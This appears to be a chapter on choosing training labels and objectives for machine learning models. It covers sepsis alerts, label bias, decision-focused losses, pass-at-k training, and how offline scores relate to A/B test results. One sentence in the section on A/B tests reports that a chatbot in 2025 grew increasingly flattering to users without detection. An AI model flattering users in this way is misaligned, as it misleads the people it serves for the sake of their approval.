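Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, supplies hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in 2021, and *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the results. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

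Sepsis models are hard to judge because of how the label is defined. No single test establishes sepsis, so researchers working from hospital records usually label a case as sepsis when they find signs of organ damage together with an order for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. The label therefore partly records when a doctor began to suspect an infection. Some inputs can also reveal that suspicion, such as the medicines and procedures a patient has received, which the second version of Epic's model uses. A model can then score well by raising its estimate after a doctor has acted, when the warning is no longer useful.

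The scoring method can hide this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies give each patient a single score, such as the highest the model produced. The model gets credit for that score even if it came after the first dose of antibiotics. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan counted only the predictions that the first version made before doctors recognised the sepsis, and its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Other outside tests of the first version, which differed in their methods and hospitals, produced AUCs as high as 0.83.

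Epic released the second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a standard definition of sepsis as its label. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic changed the label, the data and the type of model at once, so the result can't show how much the label contributed to what looks like a large improvement. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

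### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Labels are *selective* when the outcome is known only for people whom someone chose to test, treat or admit. The *Playbook* describes an organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to diabetics with high blood sugar. The usual approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high test result. This treats everyone without a result as healthy, including people who are ill but never see a doctor.

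Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom have high blood sugar. Doctors test 80 per cent of people in one district and 30 per cent in the other, without regard to who is ill. The records will show about 80 cases in the first district and 30 in the second, so a model trained on everyone will learn that the second district has much less diabetes. A model trained only on people with a test result will correctly estimate 10 per cent in both.

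The organisation chose to train the model only on tested patients and then used it to estimate risk for everyone else. This works if tested and untested people with similar records are equally likely to be ill. But doctors may order tests because of symptoms that they never write down, in which case the model will overestimate the risk of untested people. The organisation can't tell from the records by how much. It therefore planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Early on, the patients the model flagged were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

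Selective labels also affect university admissions, because a university sees grades only for the students it admits. Training on past admission decisions avoids the missing data, but when St George's Medical School in London did this, its algorithm screened out women and racial minorities (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*).

Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome, such as grades, better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed the test for gender, but the result for race was inconclusive. This test would probably not have detected the health-cost problem, because Black and White patients had similar scores on average (at the 52nd and 50th percentiles), which made the scores a poor predictor of race.

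### Leaving out inputs

A team that can't replace a flawed label may be able to limit the damage by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again. A model that includes neighbourhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better and may predict crime worse.

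A proof for a simple linear case shows that a team should leave out any input that pushes the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions among people who are alike on the other inputs. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra inputs still generally help.

They then tried this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, training two models to predict cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the program, and selected more Black patients. This qualifies the *Playbook*'s advice to focus on what a model predicts rather than on its inputs, because both matter when the label is wrong. Choosing which inputs to drop still requires some belief about how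 they relate to the true outcome, which the team can't observe.

### When is cost the right label?

Optum disputed the study's conclusion, telling Nature that cost was only one of many factors in choosing patients and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise". That fairly describes the intended process, but the enrolment figures show that the doctors' choices did little to offset the scores. In Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, the company argued that the hospital had misused a tool meant for predicting costs, and that it was unbiased for that purpose. Obermeyer agreed that the tool predicted cost equally well for both groups, but replied that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk".

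Both points can be true, because the right label depends on the decision. An insurer setting aside money for next year's bills wants to know the cost. The case for using cost is weaker for a care program, even if the hospital's only aim is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programs don't lower costs overall. The programs mainly prevent crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, so avoidable cost would be a better label than total cost. Chronic conditions are also a proxy, because the hospital wants to enrol the people who would benefit most and only assumes that these are the sickest.

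Choosing a label closer to the benefit can raise new objections. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses models used to decide who should have a scan for lung cancer. Some predict who will get the disease, while another predicts how many years of life the scan would add, which sounds closer to what patients want. But Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of poverty and where they live. A model that predicts years gained may therefore give them lower priority for reasons unrelated to the scan, and more data can't settle whether that is acceptable.

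Better labels also have gaps. The *Playbook* acknowledges that a doctor can diagnose a chronic condition only in a patient who comes in. If Black patients see doctors less often, counting diagnoses probably understates how much sicker they were. The *Playbook* recommends checking several measures, such as blood tests and blood pressure, but these too exist only for patients who came in.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, from those that are impractical to collect, such as a detailed assessment of every patient's needs. Researchers with enough money can collect only the second kind. Coots and colleagues had a good label for diabetes because a national health survey had given its participants blood tests, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them. When testing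 everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group. The group may be too small to train a model on, but large enough to compare models trained on the proxy.

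## How can the real objective be put into training, and does it help?

A team with a good label can still train a model for the wrong objective, like the shop that stocked for average demand. The team can bring the real objective into training in several ways, and the simplest does not change the trained model.

### Changing the threshold or the weights

In the spam filter example, losing a real email is nine times as bad as letting a spam message through. If an email has probability p of being spam, blocking it has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − p) and delivering it has an expected harm of p. Blocking does less expected harm when p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is the harm from a false alarm and b is the harm from a miss. The team can keep its model and move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, provided the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 90 per cent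 of the emails scored 0.9 are spam.

The alternative is to multiply the training loss on real emails by nine. The retrained model then gives an email with a 90 per cent chance of being spam a score of 0.5, because 0.9 on the spam side equals 9 × 0.1 on the other, so the usual threshold works. With plenty of data and a flexible model, both methods block the same emails. A restricted model can't fit every email well, and weighting makes it fit the real ones better. But a weighted model needs retraining whenever the relative harm of the two kinds of error changes.

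Weights can also differ from case to case. Suppose a music service gives each user one of two playlists at random and records how long they listen. A user who got playlist A and listened for 40 minutes becomes an example with the answer "A" and a weight of 40. One who got playlist B and listened for 5 minutes becomes an example with the answer "B" and a weight of 5. A classifier trained on these examples learns which playlist to give each user without predicting listening times. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, recommend training on the choice itself where possible. They cite their earlier work on Spotify playlists, where training on the choice did better than predicting each option's effect, even with more than half a billion observations.

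### Choosing a loss with the right minimum

Suppose route A always takes 25 minutes, while route B takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 70 on the fifth. For B, the mean, 30 minutes, is the forecast with the lowest squared error, and the median, 20 minutes, is the one with the lowest absolute error. A driver who wants to minimise total driving time over a year should take A, but a model trained on absolute error would forecast a shorter time for B. Wan and Liu (2026) prefer squared error for this reason in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*. If the driver has to meet a deadline, neither the mean nor the median is enough, and the model should forecast the time within which, say, 90 per cent of trips finish.

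Weather models trained on squared error produce blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 millimetres in both towns, which can't happen. Uncertainty grows with each day ahead, so maps for later days are blurrier and understate extreme weather more. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 model GraphCast on squared error, and its longer forecasts have this problem.

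Weather services express uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of different forecasts for the same day. They commonly judge ensembles by the *continuous ranked probability score*. If X and X′ are two forecasts picked at random from the ensemble and y is what happened, then:

score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the ensemble matches the true probabilities. For either town, an ensemble of identical 20-millimetre forecasts scores 20 whatever happens. If half the forecasts are 0 and half are 40, the average distance from the outcome is still 20. The average distance between two forecasts is also 20, and subtracting half of that gives a score of 10.

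The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used a version of this score to train AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble it has run operationally since July 2025. But a score computed one place at a time doesn't capture that the storm will hit exactly one town. An ensemble that drew 0 or 40 independently for each town would score just as well. Yet half its forecasts would put the storm over both towns or neither, which would matter to someone planning flood defences for the whole region.

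### Training on the quality of the decision

In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) go further and judge a forecast only by the decision it leads to. Their "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss is the true cost of the chosen option minus the true cost of the best one. The table compares two pairs of forecasts for two routes that will actually take 10 and 12 minutes. Its last column shows a related loss, SPO+.

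| Forecasts | Total squared error | Route chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 minutes | 32 | 10-minute route | 0 | 0 |
| 11.5 and 11 minutes | 3.25 | 12-minute route | 2 | 3 |

The forecasts of 14 and 16 are much less accurate, but they put the routes in the right order. With the forecasts of 11.5 and 11, the driver picks the slower route and loses two minutes.

Like a count of errors, the SPO loss is hard to train on because a small change in the forecast often leaves it unchanged. If the forecast of 11.5 falls to 11.4, the driver still takes the slower route and the loss is still 2. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived SPO+, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and responds to small changes in the forecast. With two routes, let the gap be the time of the route that is truly slower minus the time of the other. SPO+ equals the true gap minus twice the forecast gap,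 or zero if that is negative. The true gap here is 2 minutes (12 − 10) and the forecast gap for the second pair is −0.5 minutes (11 − 11.5), so the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. It reaches zero once the forecast puts the faster route at least one minute ahead.

The same idea works for a whole road network. Write c for the list of true travel times on every road and ĉ for the forecasts. For each training example, the algorithm:

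1. finds the best route under the true times c;
2. finds the best route under the adjusted times 2ĉ − c;
3. leaves the forecasts alone if the routes are the same, and otherwise lowers the forecasts on the truly best route and raises them on the other one (roads on both routes stay as they are).

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the effect with 20 examples of a choice between two roads. The travel time on each road follows a curve, which they fit with a straight line. The lines with the lowest squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who relies on them takes the wrong road over a range of conditions. The lines trained on the SPO loss fit the data very poorly and could not be used to estimate how long the trip would take, but they cross in the right place and lead to no mistakes on the 20 examples.

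SPO+ provably leads to the best decisions if the model can represent any rule, there is unlimited data, and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Squared error has the same guarantee even without symmetry. Any advantage for SPO+ must therefore come from limited data or a model that can't represent the true rule.

### What the benchmarks show

The newest result uses the decision to guide simulation rather than training. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, studied a battery operator who uses simulated prices to plan when to buy and sell electricity. They devoted more of a fixed simulation budget to the prices most likely to change the operator's decision. Compared with spreading the budget evenly, this reduced *regret*, the extra cost over that of the best decision, by 30.8 per cent on average over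 500 runs.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) uses transport experiments to compare two ways of training a model whose forecasts are used to make cautious decisions. When the true relationship was curved, the method with the larger prediction error led to better decisions. When it was a straight line, the two methods did about equally well in one of the settings tested.

SPO+ can be slow because it has to solve a decision problem at every training step. Wan and Liu avoid this by scaling each example's cost vector to length 1, weighting the example by the original length, and training on squared error. Scaling works because doubling every forecast doesn't change which route is best. The weighting is needed because a mistake does more harm when the costs are larger. On a route-finding benchmark, their method trained 4 to 100 times faster than decision-based methods. It also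 made better decisions when the model was nearly right and remained competitive when the model was badly wrong.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures. Its two tasks were finding the fastest route across a grid with 40 roads and picking the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. All the models were linear, but the true costs and values followed polynomials of increasing degree, so the models fit worse as the degree rose. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result.

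| Degree of the true relationship | Routes, squared error | Routes, SPO+ | Items, squared error | Items, SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.120% | 0.351% | 0.291% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.92% | 0.38% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 1.72% | 0.61% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 2.29% | 0.76% |

At degree 2, the difference on routes is well within the variation between runs. At degree 8, SPO+ reduces regret by more than two-thirds, though training takes about 43 seconds instead of 6. The reduction was smaller when random errors of up to 50 per cent were added to the costs. Regret on routes at degree 8 was then 20.7 per cent for squared error and 10.5 per cent for SPO+.

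These gains depend partly on the benchmark's design, because the researchers chose how badly a linear model would fit. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's original experiments, which generated data in a similar way, a more flexible method called a random forest did about as well as SPO+ once it had 5,000 examples, even though its training didn't take the decision into account. Training on absolute error also led to better routes than training on squared error in some of the cases with the most curved relationships, because absolute error is less sensitive to extreme values, even though it targets the median.

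On real share prices from 2010 to 2024, the new method in the 2026 comparison had a regret of 85.4 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for training on squared error. The new method's result varied by about 7 points across five training runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

### Training on a score that has no gradient

A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, so small changes to a failing program's text don't gradually raise its score. A team can still train a model on such a score if the model produces its outputs at random, as language models usually do. If the model produces output a with probability π(a), and that output's score is R(a), then the average score is the sum of π(a) × R(a) over all possible outputs. The probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the average does too, even though R can jump from 0 to 1. The gradient of the average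 score is the average of R(a) × the gradient of log π(a), which the team can estimate from a sample of outputs.

The team samples several outputs for the same task, scores them, and subtracts the average score from each score. Training then makes outputs that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. For example, if a passing program scores 1, a failing one scores 0, and two out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.

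This works for almost any score, including a prediction of human approval, though such predictions have problems of their own. But it is noisy and depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 per cent of batches of eight attempts will contain a success. In the other batches, all eight scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from them.

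### Training for one success in k attempts

When a model can make several attempts at a problem and a test or proof checker can pick out a correct one, the real objective is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Training for success on a single attempt gives every problem's update a weight of 1, because the objective is p. Training for at least one success in k attempts multiplies each problem's update by k(1 − p)^(k−1) instead.

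With k = 10, the weights are as follows.

| Chance of success on one attempt | Weight | Chance of at least one success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 90% | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Training a model to maximise its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts gives more weight to hard problems than ordinary training does, and less weight to those it already solves more than about 23 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Raising the single-attempt success rate from 1 to 2 per cent adds 8.7 percentage points to the chance of success within ten attempts, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent adds less than 0.1 points.

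The two objectives can favour different models. Suppose model A always solves one problem and never solves another, while model B solves them 50 and 30 per cent of the time. With one attempt at each problem, A solves 50 per cent on average and B solves 40 per cent. With ten attempts, A still solves 50 per cent, but B solves about 98.5 per cent. B is much better for a programmer who can use reliable tests to find a correct answer among the ten, and A is better for a user who sees only one answer.

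The model must also solve a hard problem occasionally to learn from it, even when hard problems are given large weights. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of batches of ten attempts will contain no correct answer, and those batches produce an update of zero even with a weight of 9.1.

### When ordinary prediction does better

Training on the decision can waste information. Suppose a courier's travel times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and each minute late carries nine times the penalty of each minute early. The courier should then allow enough time for 90 per cent of trips. One way to estimate this allowance is to calculate the mean and standard deviation of past trips and add 1.28 standard deviations to the mean. Training on the decision instead means picking the allowance that would have had the lowest total penalty on those trips. After 100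 trips, the bell-curve estimate will typically be off by about 1.35 minutes and the direct estimate by about 1.7, so the direct method needs about 60 per cent more trips to be as precise.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that if the assumed family of models contains the truth and there is enough data, fitting the model by maximum likelihood, the standard method, and then optimising does at least as well as training on the decision. Average regret is no higher, and regret above any given level is no more likely. This is because maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates from a large sample, while training on the decision uses only the part of the data that affects the cost of past decisions.

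The order reverses if the assumed family of distributions is wrong. Suppose 85 per cent of the courier's trips take 20 minutes and the other 15 per cent take 60 because a bridge is closed. The mean is 26 minutes and the standard deviation is about 14.3, so the bell-curve method allows 44 minutes. That is far too long on most days and too short whenever the bridge is closed. If each minute early adds 1 unit of loss, this allowance gives an average loss of 42 units per trip, while the best allowance, 60 minutes, gives 34. More data won't close this gap for the bell-curve method, but the direct method will find the best allowance once it has enough trips.

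*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that the difference can grow with the amount of data when the model is right. In a simple version of the paper's example, a trader sees a signal between −1 and 1 and either buys or sells one unit of an asset. The expected return equals the signal, but actual returns are noisy. The trader knows that the expected return rises one-for-one with the signal but has to estimate the cut-off above which to buy. The true cut-off is 0.

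The ordinary method estimates the cut-off from the average difference between signals and returns, so every past example contributes to the estimate. The direct method picks the cut-off that would have earned the most on the past examples. That total stays the same when the cut-off moves between two neighbouring signals, and changes only by one example's noisy return when the cut-off moves past that example. In the simulations, ten times as much data cut the ordinary method's regret about tenfold but the direct method's less than fivefold.

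Their result also helps explain why imperfect forecasts often lead to good decisions. Suppose the true difference between two routes is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 minutes, and a forecast is always 2 minutes too favourable to one of them. A driver who follows the forecast will choose wrongly on 10 per cent of days and lose an average of 1 minute on those days, or 0.1 minutes per day overall. If the error is 1 minute, the driver will choose wrongly half as often and lose half as much each time, so the overall loss is a quarter as large. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the loss from small errors shrinks in this way for any decision where costs add up similarly. A team that can halve its forecasting error may therefore have little left to gain from a special loss function.

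Most real models are somewhat wrong, and how wrong they are affects whether training on the decision helps. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error from using the wrong family of models with the error from noise in the data. Ordinary fitting does best when noise causes much more error, and training on the decision does better when the wrong family does. When the two errors are about the same size, either method can win, depending on how the model is wrong. The error from noise shrinks as a team collects data, but the error from a fixed, wrong family doesn't, so the case for training on the decision gets stronger. It weakens again if the team uses the extra data to fit a more flexible model.

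Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary forecasting models also have practical advantages, since they are quick to train with existing tools and a person can look at a forecast before deciding what to do.

### When a proxy makes the better decision

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that the wrong target can do as well as the right one, or better. Suppose an advertiser wants to show an ad to customers only if it would raise their chance of buying by more than 1 percentage point. For one customer, the true effect is 3 points. An unbiased estimate from a small experiment has a standard error of 3 points, so it falls below the threshold about 25 per cent of the time. An estimate from a large set of ordinary records averages 7 points because of bias, with a standard error of 1 point. This second estimate has almost twice the average squared error, but it almost never leads to the wrong decision.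 If the bias had instead pushed the estimate down to an average of 0, it would usually lead to the wrong decision, and more records of the same kind would make that more certain.

One test of a proxy used data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads to a random 85 per cent of 13,979,592 users. One model predicted how much the ad would raise each user's chance of buying, which is what the advertiser wants to know. The other, the proxy, predicted only who would buy without seeing an ad. It was trained only on users who hadn't seen one, so the first model had more than six times as much training data. On users held back from training, targeting ads with the proxy led to at least as many purchases as targeting them with the first model, for any number of ads.

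The proxy worked because the users most likely to buy without the ad were also those the ad influenced most, and purchases are much easier to predict than the effect of an ad. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect predictions of outcomes to be a reasonable substitute for estimates of effects when the two are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the firm only needs to rank people. They don't expect this to work everywhere. For example, a phone company that sends offers to the customers most likely to leave may reach people no offer would keep, or even prompt some customers to leave. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore recommend testing targeting policies, including those based on proxies, in randomised experiments.

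## Do better scores before launch mean better results with users?

Before launch, a team usually judges a new version of a model by an *offline score*, a metric computed on stored data about how people reacted to the old version. If a video recommender's old version never showed a user a certain video, the data don't indicate whether the user would have clicked on it, so suggesting it doesn't raise the new version's score.

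An A/B test avoids this problem by trying both versions on real users. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. The test also captures the effects of things the offline score leaves out, such as speed. The travel site Booking.com once slowed its pages on purpose to measure the effect. *150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of the company's experience, reports that about 30 per cent more delay reduced conversions (visits that end in a booking) by about 0.5 per cent. A more accurate model that takes longer to answer could therefore lose money.

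An A/B test is the closest most companies get to measuring the real objective, but it measures only what they can log while it runs. This is why Zinkevich holds that launch decisions rest on proxies. A two-week test can't show how users will behave after a year. It also misses harms that nobody logs, as when A/B tests in 2025 failed to detect that a chatbot was increasingly flattering users. Another problem arises if both versions learn from one shared log, because the old version then improves from data that the new one collected, and the measured difference shrinks.

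Small effects also take many visitors to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors buy something and a new model raises this to 5.05 per cent. The company needs about three million visitors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Offline scores take almost no resources by comparison, which makes them attractive if they correctly predict which model will do better with users.

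### Booking.com's comparison

Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez (2019) reviewed about 150 models at Booking.com and checked whether offline gains turned into business gains. They compared 23 pairs of models, each pairing a model that had already proved its value in a randomised trial with a proposed replacement. The offline score was AUC for models that classify and *mean reciprocal rank* for models that rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, averaged over all cases. They measured the business metric, usually something like the conversion rate, in a new randomised trial.

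Most of the new models had better offline scores, but the size of the improvement was not a useful predictor of the company's business result. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

That interval is wide, and noise in the business metric pulls any correlation towards zero. If four-fifths of the variation in measured business effects were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.27, just inside the interval. The comparison also covers only attempts to improve models that already worked, so it doesn't show whether models are worth having in the first place. Booking.com's machine learning projects tended to earn more than its other successful projects, which suggests that they are.

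Bernardi and his co-authors suggest four explanations. One is that, after years of improvement, a better prediction may add no business value because it no longer changes what anyone books. Another is that the old and new models agree about most users. In an example from Motohashi (2019), *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and its replacement fixes half of the errors but adds new ones in 5 per cent of cases. Accuracy rises to 85 per cent, but only 15 per cent of users see anything different. Testing on everyone dilutes the effect, while testing only on those 15 per cent gives a smaller sample.

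The third explanation is that very accurate predictions can unsettle customers, which the paper calls an "uncanny valley" effect. The last is that the model predicts a proxy too well. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical choices hurt conversion.

Only the last explanation means that the company had the wrong target. The first two would make the correlation weak even if the target were perfect. The 23 comparisons can't show how much each explanation contributed.

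### Companies whose offline scores worked

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models using *interleaving*, which mixes the results of two models on one page and counts which model's products people buy. Each shopper in effect compares both models, so the method needs far fewer shoppers than an A/B test.

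They then measured how often each of 36 offline metrics would have picked the model that sold more units. The best metrics picked the winner in 94 per cent of all pairs, and in 97 per cent of the 101 pairs with a statistically clear winner. One of these was *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives more credit for placing good items near the top. If a shopper bought one product, the model scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

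Those metrics counted a product as good if someone had bought it. Other versions used an estimated probability of purchase, corrected for the fact that people buy more from the top of a page. Despite this correction, they picked the winner in only 62 to 75 per cent of all pairs. Accuracy depended much more on the label than on the formula.

Amazon's result conflicts with Booking.com's less than it seems to. Picking the better of two models is easier than predicting how much better it is, and most of Amazon's pairs had a clear winner. Amazon's offline label, a purchase, was also nearly the same as its business metric, units purchased. At Booking.com, the offline score often measured something less closely tied to a sale, such as a click.

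*Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, supports this reading. It looks at the early stages of the ad system, which cut a huge pool of ads down to a shortlist. Its metric divides the expected revenue of the ads a model shortlists by that of the best possible shortlist. If the best two ads are worth 10 and 8, a model that picks ads worth 10 and 5 scores 15/18, or 0.83, and one that picks ads worth 8 and 1 scores 9/18, or 0.5. *Recall*, the share of the best ads that a model finds, is 0.5 for both models because each found one of the best two.

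The researchers deployed several models and, for each offline metric, fitted a straight line relating it to online revenue. The table gives R², the share of the variation in revenue that the line accounts for. "Matching" is the first filtering stage and "pre-ranking" is the second.

| Offline metric | Pre-ranking | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-weighted metric | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| NDCG | 0.793 | 0.315 |
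| Recall | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Pairs in the right order | 0.140 | 0.259 |

So one could use results from the same company to report that offline scores predict revenue very well or hardly at all. The revenue-weighted metric also relies on another model later in the system to forecast the "expected revenue", so any error in that forecast carries over into the metric.

Improving a model on one offline metric can also make it worse on another. At the German online shop OTTO, Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They randomly split users into five groups, each with a different setting, and collected about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks. A setting with 1 per cent higher recall on clicks had a click rate about 0.9 per cent higher, but the share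 of clicks that led to an order was about 0.2 per cent lower. Recall multiplied by a second metric, the share of correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order, predicted the number of units sold. Their statistics treat every impression as a separate observation, but the offline metrics took only five values, so the evidence is weaker than 26.5 million impressions would suggest. All five settings also belonged to one model, so the study does not show whether the same metrics could rank models of different designs.

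Reports from 2026 are mostly favourable. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a delivery app where gains in mean reciprocal rank "had consistently translated into online wins" with earlier models. The first version of the new model raised first-time orders from a shop by 5.5 per cent and overall conversion by 0.16 per cent. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) used stored data to predict what would happen if a new rule made the site look for shopping results less often. The predictions were nearly exact for how often the site would look, which the rule decides directly. For clicks, they got the direction right but were less accurate, because clicks also depend on later stages of the system and on users.

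Companies have more reason to publish launches that worked than ones that didn't, so these reports probably make offline scores look better at predicting online results than they are. Academic comparisons need even more caution, because most have no online result to check against. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) found that differences between recommenders may depend as much on how researchers filter and split the data as on the quality of the models.

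### When the online metric rises and the product gets worse

Everything so far assumes that the online metric correctly measures whether users are better served, but it can mislead. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment on the search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, both measures the company wanted to increase. People were searching again because their first attempt had failed, and clicking on ads because the ads had become more useful than the results.

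The solution was to split queries per user into sessions (visits) per user multiplied by queries per session. Someone who finds an answer quickly needs fewer queries in that session but is likely to come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the main measure. It is harder to raise without helping users, but few experiments change it by a detectable amount.

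A result can also reverse over time. If a search engine shows more ads, revenue usually rises at once, but over the following months users may learn that the ads are not worth looking at. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google called this *ads blindness* in a 2015 paper. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 20 per cent in the first weeks, and users then gradually become 20 per cent less likely to click on any ad. Revenue ends up 4 per cent below where it started (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), but a two-week test would show a large gain.

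To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks then had to come from what the users had learned. A second design measured the learning while the experiment was still running, by comparing people who had seen the new ads for months with people who were seeing them for the first time that day. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed. The researchers identified users by browser cookies, which people delete, so the experiments probably understated the learning.

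The quality of past ads drove the change. Users who had seen relevant ads leading to good pages became more likely to click, while those who had seen poor ads became less likely to. Google used the results to predict long-term revenue from short-term measures, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. In this case, the company's long-term interest matched its users' interest, and the short-term metric conflicted with both.

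### Engagement and what people say they want

Better scores and better results with users need not go together, even in the long run. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent, and A/B tests that measure engagement will favour a ranking that produces more of it. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's users wanted to see the posts this kind of ranking chose. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the top posts from their personalised timeline and, at the same moment, the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The users then rated about ten posts from each set, in random order. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see posts like these on Twitter.

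Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but for political posts they preferred those in the chronological timeline. In the personalised timeline, 62 per cent of political posts expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological one. Users also said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side.

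Because each user rated posts from both timelines, differences between users can't explain the results. The study shows that engagement was a passable proxy for stated preference on average but a poor one for political posts, which the average alone would not have shown. It doesn't show how months of either timeline would affect users, because it didn't change what they saw afterwards.

A defender of engagement can reply that what people say is no better a guide to what they want than what they do. People may say what they think they should, such as asking for serious news and then never reading it. They also rate posts one at a time, although their enjoyment of an evening online depends on the mix. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected posts by stated preference, anger and hostility in the feed fell, but users would also have seen less from the other political side, which could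 strengthen echo chambers.

The reply is a good reason not to simply replace engagement with what people say they want. But it doesn't justify relying on engagement alone, because the two measures have different faults. A post that people both click on and say they want is a safer choice than one that does well on only one measure. Where the two disagree, more engagement data won't resolve the disagreement.

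### Why a proxy can give the better decision

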